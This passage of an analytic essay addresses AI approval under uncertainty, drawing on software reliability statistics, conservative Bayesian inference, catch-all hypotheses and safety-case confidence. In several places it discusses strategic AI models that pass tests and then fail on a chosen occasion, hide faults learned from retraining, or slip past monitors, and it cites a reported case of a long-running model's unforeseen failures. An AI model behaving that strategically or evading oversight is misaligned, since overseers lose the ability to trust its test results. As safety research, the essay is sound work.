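Before the first toss, the probability ranges from 0 to 1, and the range narrows as the tosses accumulate. The same formula works for a program that either fails or succeeds on each run. The upper probability of failure on the next run falls to 0.1% after about 2,000 runs without failure if the cap is 2, and after about 20,000 if the cap is 20. Bradley thinks the choice of cap depends on how much risk of error a person will accept, and that rationality does not determine it.

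This solution probably does not carry over to alignment. We can see how a coin lands, but we have to infer whether a system is aligned from how it behaves. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) studies such hidden variables and proves a condition under which a person who starts out nearly ignorant cannot learn about them. The main cause is that the priors considered include some arbitrarily close to certainty. Removing those priors would allow learning, but the paper finds no principled way to decide where to cut.

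Rinard offers at least an upper limit on the probability. Suppose one urn holds a million marbles, all green except for one white, and we know nothing about a second urn. We should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn, so our probability of drawing green from the second must be below 99.9999% on every prior in the set. By the same reasoning, an approver who knows nothing about a system should not be 99.9999% sure that it is misaligned, and 19 independent passes of the kind in the table would then be enough. Rinard adds that the range has no exact endpoint, just as there is no last shade of red. This vagueness is tolerable when moving the endpoint adds only a few passes to the number required.

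In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) treats inertia as stubbornness. Many philosophers think a person with precise probabilities should keep an open mind, meaning that each of their beliefs could be changed by some possible evidence. Moss applies the same requirement to a credal set as a whole, so a set that no evidence could move is irrational even if we can't identify a prior in it that is at fault. I find this persuasive as a criticism of the full range, but it gives an approver little help in choosing a narrower one, because upper limits of 99% and 99.9999% both meet the requirement.

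Other researchers change the formal model. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) stops treating all the priors alike once observations come in and concludes, partly based on a conjecture, that this effectively removes inertia. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* (2024) defends an older system by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which avoids inertia in a wide range of circumstances. But Kyburg based probabilities on known frequencies, which an approver of advanced AI lacks.

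All these answers have much the same implication for approval. Someone has to set an upper limit below 100% on the probability of misalignment before the tests can count, and that limit cannot come from the tests.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a program met the strictest safety requirements then in use. The most quoted requirement, for passenger aircraft, was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and it is only one of many systems on board.

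Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must first watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

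An observer who starts out more confident needs less testing, but this helps little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Finding and fixing faults is not enough either, because the faults that often cause errors show up first and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

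Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that confirming a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight would take over a million years of testing with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side.

An AI developer can run far more copies than that, and a million would get through the same number of hours in about 14 months. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, running more copies only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test conditions, which may differ from the rate in use. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of what the program will meet in operation, and they warn that nobody knew how to carry a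 reliability figure from one environment to another.

About twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still thought their basic message was right. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the program judging each result could recognise a failure. The requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one set for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

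Readers often credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They replied that they had never proposed one, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the state of knowledge, all of which change. When a requirement is out of reach, they thought a society could deploy the system with limited confidence, decide not to deploy it, or openly accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. They objected to keeping the strict requirement on paper and certifying the system by a method that could not show it had been met. An AI regulator has the same three options.

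### Conservative Bayesian inference

If some confidence has to be there before testing, an assessor needs to know how much. Conservative Bayesian inference answers this without requiring a complete prior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, set out the method, which works like this:

1. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the software fails on at most one run in a million. This leaves open a great many priors.
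2. The assessor chooses the claim to demonstrate, for example that the software fails on at most one run in 10,000.
3. A mathematical argument finds the prior that is consistent with step 1 and gives the least confidence in the claim after n runs without failure.
4. Bayes' rule turns that prior into a final figure, and no other permitted prior gives a lower one.

The worst prior in this case has a simple form. It puts the whole 90% on a failure rate of exactly one in a million, the highest that the assessor's statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where the software is unacceptable but has the best chance of surviving the tests. With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the one in a million and b for the one in 10,000, the result is

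confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For 99% confidence, n has to be about 24,220. Software that fails once in a million runs has a 98% chance of completing that many without a failure, and software that fails once in 10,000 has a 9% chance. A clean record is therefore 11 times as likely from the good software, which raises the odds in its favour from 9:1 to 99:1.

| Prior confidence in one failure per million runs | Clean runs needed for 99% confidence in at most one per 10,000 |
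|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 90% | 24,200 |
| 50% | 46,400 |
| 10% | 68,600 |
| 1% | 92,800 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

In the last row, the worst prior puts all its probability just above one in 10,000, so the confidence is zero however large n is. This is another case of belief inertia. But lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 1% only roughly quadruples the testing required. An assessor with even a weak but real reason to think the software might be very good can become much more confident by testing it.

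The method fits well with the maxmin rule. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe the assessor's partial statement as a credal set and the decision as a maxmin choice between accepting and rejecting the software. They also warn that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The worst prior for a claim about the failure rate can differ from the worst prior for a claim about the next thousand runs, so an approver can't use one cautious prior for every claim.

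### When more successes reduce confidence

The figure of 24,220 depends on the runs being independent. Salako and Zhao examine what happens if the assessor has some doubt about this. The runs may instead be positively correlated, meaning that a failure on one makes failure on the next more likely. In the extreme case, the software either passes every run or fails every run, so a long series of successes is no more informative than a single success.

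Suppose the assessor from the worked case gives a 1% probability to positive correlation and none to negative correlation. The worst prior now puts that 1% on software that is just bad enough to be unacceptable and whose runs all turn out the same way. Their model then gives these results:

| Clean runs | Confidence if runs are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
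| 24,220 | 99% | 98.0% |
| 68,000 | 99.99% | 98.8% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 97.1% |
| 5,000,000 | almost 100% | 38% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.4% |

Confidence never reaches 99%, and it starts to fall after about 68,000 runs. It falls because software with a failure rate of one in a million would probably fail at least once in five million runs, so a record with no failures begins to look suspicious, as if the test cases were too easy or the program that checks the answers were broken. The true failure rate could be much lower than one in a million, but the assessor never claimed any confidence in that, so the worst prior doesn't include it.

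A small doubt about whether test runs are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 runs without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 4.7 in 100,000, if the runs are independent. With a prior probability of only 0.35% that the runs are positively correlated, they give 99% confidence only that the rate is at most 1 in 10.

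There are two exceptions. First, a few failures during testing can help, because software whose runs all turn out the same way could not have produced a mixed record. Approvers should be careful here, since a failure in an alignment test may itself be strong evidence of misalignment. Second, some software might have no faults at all, such as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. If the assessor's 90% is confidence in perfection, a clean record of any length never lowers it, because perfect software would produce the same record. With the same 1% doubt, confidence rises towards 98.9% but no further, because the only explanations left are perfect software and perfectly correlated runs, and more runs cannot distinguish between them.

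### Where could the confidence come from?

Approval therefore has to rest partly on evidence from outside the tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reached the same conclusion for self-driving cars, which also depend on machine learning. For the most demanding requirements, this other evidence has to justify very strong prior beliefs. According to Salako and Muhammad, such evidence usually comes from successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. Each of these sources has a weaker counterpart for AI systems.

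If a developer's method has produced an aligned model n times out of n, and we began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten aligned predecessors would make it about 92% probable that the next model is aligned. Reaching the approval threshold this way would take about 1,000. Even 92% is generous, because the calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that the old ones really were aligned. The second assumption is hard to check if the only evidence is that they passed their tests.

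Engineers can learn more from evidence about a predecessor when they have reason to think the new version is no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to new versions of a self-driving car, and to the same car in a new environment, by letting the assessor state partial knowledge of how the two failure rates are related. This could work for a minor update to an AI model, but it is much less convincing for a more capable successor, because greater capability may be what allows a model to behave strategically.

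Proof would be the best source of evidence, but nobody has a formal description of alignment to use in one. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and may not hold for the real thing. Developers could more realistically prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as that a halt order always cuts the model's network access. That would reduce the possible loss but not change the probability of misalignment.

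Using several safeguards might also help, though less than their number suggests. When different teams wrote programs for the same task in experiments, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for all of them. Two monitors trained on similar examples of deception may likewise miss the same unfamiliar kind.

Another option is to build confidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a vehicle's deployment starts small and conservative predictions about the next limited period determine how far to expand it. This method quantifies the staged approval that AI companies already practise, but it still needs some initial confidence.

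### Where the comparison with software fails

If the tests of an aircraft program are unrepresentative by accident, engineers can look for the cause and correct it, but a strategic model may adapt to the correction. Training a model on the alignment tests it failed may also teach it to hide the fault, a risk engineers don't face when they fix ordinary software.

Reliability theory also treats failures as events that occur at some rate in ordinary use. A strategic model could instead behave well until a particular occasion and then fail, and even a test that reproduced ordinary use perfectly would not measure the probability of that failure.

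The closest match in reliability theory is the software that might be perfect. An aligned model never betrays its users on purpose, so for this kind of failure it counts as perfect, and a strategic model that passes every test plays the part of perfectly correlated runs. If s is the prior probability of such a strategic model and a is the prior probability of alignment, then confidence in alignment can rise no further than

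a / (a + s).

If a is 90%, getting past 99.9% requires s to be below about 0.09% before the first test.

Behavioural tests can support the rest of the estimate well, but they can't provide that 0.09%. It would have to come from evidence about how, and how often, training produces strategic models, or from inspecting the model's internals. An approver could ask the developer to state this figure separately from its test results and to say what supports it apart from the model's good behaviour.

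## Failure modes no one has thought of

An approver can ask how probable it is that a model is strategic and look for evidence, but can't do the same for a failure mode that no one has thought of. Suppose evaluators list four ways in which the system in the running example could be misaligned, and conclude that their combined probability is between 0.01% and 0.08%. The whole range is below the approval threshold of about 0.1%. But if there is a fifth way, with a probability of 2%, the approver should refuse. More caution about the four listed failures might widen the range, but it would be wide enough to account for the fifth only by luck.

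*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) treats unforeseen failure modes as a separate kind of uncertainty. Error bars reflect random variation and missing information about the quantities in an analysis, so a possibility left out of the analysis doesn't widen them. The financial risk models in use before 2008, for instance, left out the possibility that mortgages in distant regions would fail together. More data of the same kind may only add false confidence, as with a turkey that trusts its farmer more after every feeding and is most confident just before it is slaughtered.

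In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can usually specify and bound the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this is not true of advanced AI, which has general abilities and works in open-ended settings. They add that there is no objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough.

### The catch-all hypothesis

In a 1962 discussion reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), the statistician Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list includes every hypothesis that might explain the data. Leonard Savage answered, in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), that the list could be completed with a general "something else", as long as one could say in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. In the approval of an AI system, the catch-all hypothesis is that the system is misaligned in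 some way that is not on the list.

When the possible loss is 1,000 times the benefit, a "rather improbable" catch-all is still too probable for approval. A catch-all with a probability of 1% would hardly matter to a chemist measuring a melting point, but 1% is ten times the approval threshold of 0.1%. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses when people who reason with probabilities may leave out implausible alternatives, and notes that similar problems arise in decision theory.

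Some philosophers would make the catch-all much more probable than 1%. Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* reports Abner Shimony's view that scientists should give it a fairly high prior probability, because the theory that eventually succeeded was often one that nobody had yet conceived. This is good advice about theories, but it doesn't transfer directly to approving AI systems. Our understanding of how AI systems form their aims is very probably incomplete, but that doesn't make a catastrophic flaw in a particular system very probable, just as the faults in Newton's physics didn't make bridges fall down.

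Updating the catch-all on evidence is a harder problem. Suppose evaluators start with a 10% probability of misalignment, made up of 9.8% for listed failures and 0.2% for the catch-all. Five passes like those in the earlier examples lower the probability of a listed failure to about 0.04%. But if the tests provide no evidence about unlisted failures, the catch-all's share of the risk rises from a fiftieth to more than four-fifths, and the total is still about 0.27%, which is too high for approval.

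Another evaluator might think the same tests would have exposed nine in ten of the unlisted failures. The total then falls to about 0.07%, and the approver can approve the system. The test results don't show which evaluator is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that scientists can often agree on how probable some evidence is if a specific hypothesis is true, but can't expect the same agreement about the catch-all. Scientists comparing two theories can avoid the problem because they only need to know how much more probable one is than the other. An approver has to include the catch-all in the sum because approval depends on the actual probability of misalignment.

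According to the encyclopedia, when someone describes a new hypothesis, its probability is "peeled off" the catch-all, which shrinks as the list of hypotheses grows. This works well when the subject stays the same, but in AI, each generation of models may add new ways of failing before researchers have finished describing the old ones.

The catch-all also shows the risk in a common safety argument, in which a developer lists the ways a system could cause harm, rules them out one by one, and concludes that the system is safe. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues more generally that reasoning by elimination is not warranted where we have reason to expect plausible alternatives that nobody has conceived. Ruling out the listed failures is still worthwhile, since it removed nearly all of the 9.8% in the example, but it can't remove the rest.

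### Reasoning about what one is unaware of

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the fullest account of how to make decisions with an incomplete list of possibilities. They say a person is aware of a possibility if the person could take it into account now, without more evidence or reflection. In this sense, the early industrialists were unaware of global warming, and someone who has momentarily forgotten a danger is unaware of it.

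They doubt that a catch-all can mean "every other way the world might be", because nobody can conceive of the complete set from which to subtract the known possibilities. They prefer a "subjective catch-all", which stands for whatever the decision-maker suspects is missing and might later be able to describe. It gets its own column in the decision table, with a probability and a value for each option.

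Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer the plan to doing nothing in every listed scenario and still reject it, because the unlisted outcomes seem bad enough to outweigh the rest. The policy-maker is still maximising expected value and doesn't need a special rule for caution. An approver could refuse an AI system on the same grounds. The extra column applies to refusal too and can include unforeseen benefits, but a benefit would have to be enormous to balance an unforeseen loss of 1,000.

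Steele and Stefánsson suggest basing the numbers in that column on how novel and complex the situation is and how similar decisions have turned out. They also show how to infer a person's opinion of the catch-all from their choices. That is useful for studying decisions, but an approver who has not yet decided has made no choice to infer it from.

Their principle of Awareness Reflection is more practical. If people expect to become aware of new possibilities, and to be no less rational or well informed when they do, their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have then. Suppose an approver puts the probability of misalignment at 0.05%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that researchers will describe a new failure mode within a year that raises the figure to 2%, and that it will otherwise fall to 0.04%. The average is about 0.24%, so the approver should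 use that figure now and refuse approval.

Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a betting argument: someone who violates it can accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. But the principle only makes an approver's opinions consistent. It does not determine whether the chance of an unpleasant discovery is 10% or 0.1%. Steele and Stefánsson also find no general rule for revising probabilities after a discovery. Some economists and philosophers have proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities, but Steele and Stefánsson reply that this holds only if the discovery has no bearing on those possibilities. Discoveries about AI often will. For example, someone who discovers a new way for models to hide their aims has a reason to reconsider every earlier test that a model passed.

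### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Even an approver who can't think of anything missing from the list should allow for a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

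Suppose a developer's case puts the risk of misalignment at one in a million. The approver thinks there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 10% if it did. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

That is a thousand times the stated figure and just above the approval threshold. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the first would not help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. A physicist spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. If an AI developer offered that figure instead of one in a million, the total in the example would still be 0.1%.

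The table shows the total for other values, with the stated risk kept at one in a million.

| Chance that the case is flawed | Risk if flawed is 1% | Risk if flawed is 10% | Risk if flawed is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

If the case is flawed, a natural choice is to assume the risk is whatever the approver would have believed without it. Approvers who use best guesses and those who use upper probabilities then disagree again. With a 1% chance of a flaw, an approver whose best guess of the risk was 1% can approve, while one who uses an upper probability of 10% narrowly cannot.

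Is a 1% chance of a flaw reasonable? Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide errors into three types:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating.
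- The model may leave something out. A 1954 nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

A safety case for an AI system could fail in any of these ways, and the theory behind it is much less mature than nuclear physics was in 1954.

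A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider put the risk at under two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although anyone alive to do the analysis would have observed that survival. Their corrected estimate was lower, at under one in a trillion. This is why the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed matters as much as the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that this risk is the hardest term to estimate.

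They also apply the argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong, in which case approvers should take stated figures at face value, the total in the AI example falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. They regard this tenfold change as modest, which it is for someone comparing one in a million with one in a thousand, but it settles the decision for an approver whose estimate is near the threshold.

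The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 0.01% of the time, and the total risk falls to about 0.001%. Even if a flaw in one meant a 10% chance of a flaw in the other, the total risk would be only 0.01%. Physicists did something similar for the Geneva collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, and that stable ones would be dangerous only if they could shed their electric charge in a way that current physics makes unlikely. They also argued that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars. An AI developer could likewise combine evidence about a model's internals with evidence that its containment would hold whatever the model's aims.

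### How much confidence a safety case can support

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the probability that a safety case is sound. They used part of a published safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five and shutting the system down within one more. Each step needs evidence and a reason to trust that evidence, which makes six components. The seventh is the assumption that the three steps together establish the claim.

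If the components are independent and the claim needs all of them, the confidence in the claim is the product of the seven. For 95% overall, each must be about 99.3% certain, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. For 99.9% overall, each must be about 99.99% certain:

0.999^(1/7) ≈ 0.99986.

The doubt allowed about each component falls from about 1 in 140 to 1 in 7,000. Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% confidence would be extremely difficult to reach, and a full safety case has many more components. The stricter standard would also be difficult to check, because showing with 95% confidence that an assessor is wrong less than once in 7,000 judgments would require about 21,000 independent judgments without an error.

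An approver may not need 99.9% confidence in a safety case, because a system can be aligned even if its safety case fails. If the risk would be 10% without the case, 99% confidence in the case reduces it to about 0.1%, and the approver must then be about 99.86% confident in each of seven components. That is less demanding, but still far above what Barrett and colleagues expect developers to achieve.

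They warn that the components are not really independent, since the same team and budget may support all of them. Such links can make a claim that needs every component more likely to hold. If all seven always held or failed together, 99.9% confidence in each would give 99.9% confidence overall. But the claim can never be more certain than its least certain component. The method also penalises thoroughness, because adding a necessary component that is even slightly doubtful lowers the total.

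Confidence in a claim could be much higher if several arguments support it and only one has to succeed. Two independent arguments that are each 97% certain together give about 99.9% confidence. Links between the arguments lower that figure, because a shared mistake can defeat both. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether developers can find practical ways to reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

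Nobody can test for attacks that no one has imagined, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release to catch them. If the monitoring is in doubt, the method requires an assessment of the resulting risk, which is difficult because it depends on how likely and how harmful the unimagined attacks are. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which limits the damage whatever its cause.

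### A failure that testing missed

In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model built to work by itself for very long periods had failed in new ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The failures appeared after the company had given some employees access under monitoring. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

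OpenAI explains that evaluations designed for shorter tasks can miss what happens over longer ones, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Those evaluations may still have measured what they were meant to measure. But running more of them would have done little to cover long tasks, so the number of tests a system has passed is a poor measure of how much of its behaviour those tests cover.

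This case shows that a leading developer's list of failures was incomplete when the type of model changed, which is when Steele and Stefánsson would expect surprises. It also shows that people can discover unlisted failures without suffering the full loss if access is limited and someone is watching. But one case, chosen because something went wrong, can't show how often tests miss a serious failure. The new tests cover the failures OpenAI found, but the company says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

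### Do unknown failures put the threshold out of reach?

Every technology has failure modes that nobody has thought of, so their mere possibility is no argument against approving AI in particular, and neither is belief inertia. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that, by their reasoning, we shouldn't even drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. Price replies to a similar objection that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are very far from tiny.

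Both replies depend on dangers that people have already described. To argue that unlisted failures in particular make the threshold impossible to meet, a critic has to show that they are worse for AI than for other technologies. They could be worse by being larger in scale, harder to reverse or more often missed in advance.

A 0.2% chance of an unlisted failure matters little if the failure would do 10 units of harm, but it rules out approval if the failure would do 1,000. Without knowing how the system might fail, an approver can still measure some of what determines the scale of the harm, such as how many people use the system, how many copies run at once and which other systems it can control. These measurements are a better guide for a system with narrow access than for one that could acquire more access.

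Irreversibility is only partly measurable. Developers can time how quickly they detect a problem and shut a system down, and anyone can see whether copies of the model are already on other people's computers. But there is no way to measure whether the harm from an unforeseen failure could be undone, because that depends on what the failure is.

The record of anticipating failures is the easiest of the three to measure, although developers would have to start keeping it properly. Before each release, a developer could publish a list of the failures it had considered, and an outside body could later count how many of the serious failures that occurred were on it. If half were, and the same proportion held for catastrophic failures, an estimate of 0.05% for the listed ones would imply a total of 0.1%, again at the threshold. If three-quarters were, the total would be about 0.07%, below the threshold,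 and the approver could go ahead.

Statisticians can also estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 10 of 1,000 recorded incidents were the only ones of their kind, the next incident has about a 1% chance of being a new kind. However, the method requires complete records, and Jackson and colleagues report concerns that developers publicise successes more than failures. The method also doesn't estimate how bad the new kind of incident will be.

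Both measures come from failures that people survived and recorded, mostly in less capable systems. They could show that a developer's lists are poor, which would be a strong reason to refuse a release with a possible loss of 1,000. A good record would be weaker evidence for approval, because a developer could anticipate every ordinary failure and still miss the first catastrophic one. The more similar the approver thinks ordinary and catastrophic failures are, the more a good record should lower the catch-all.
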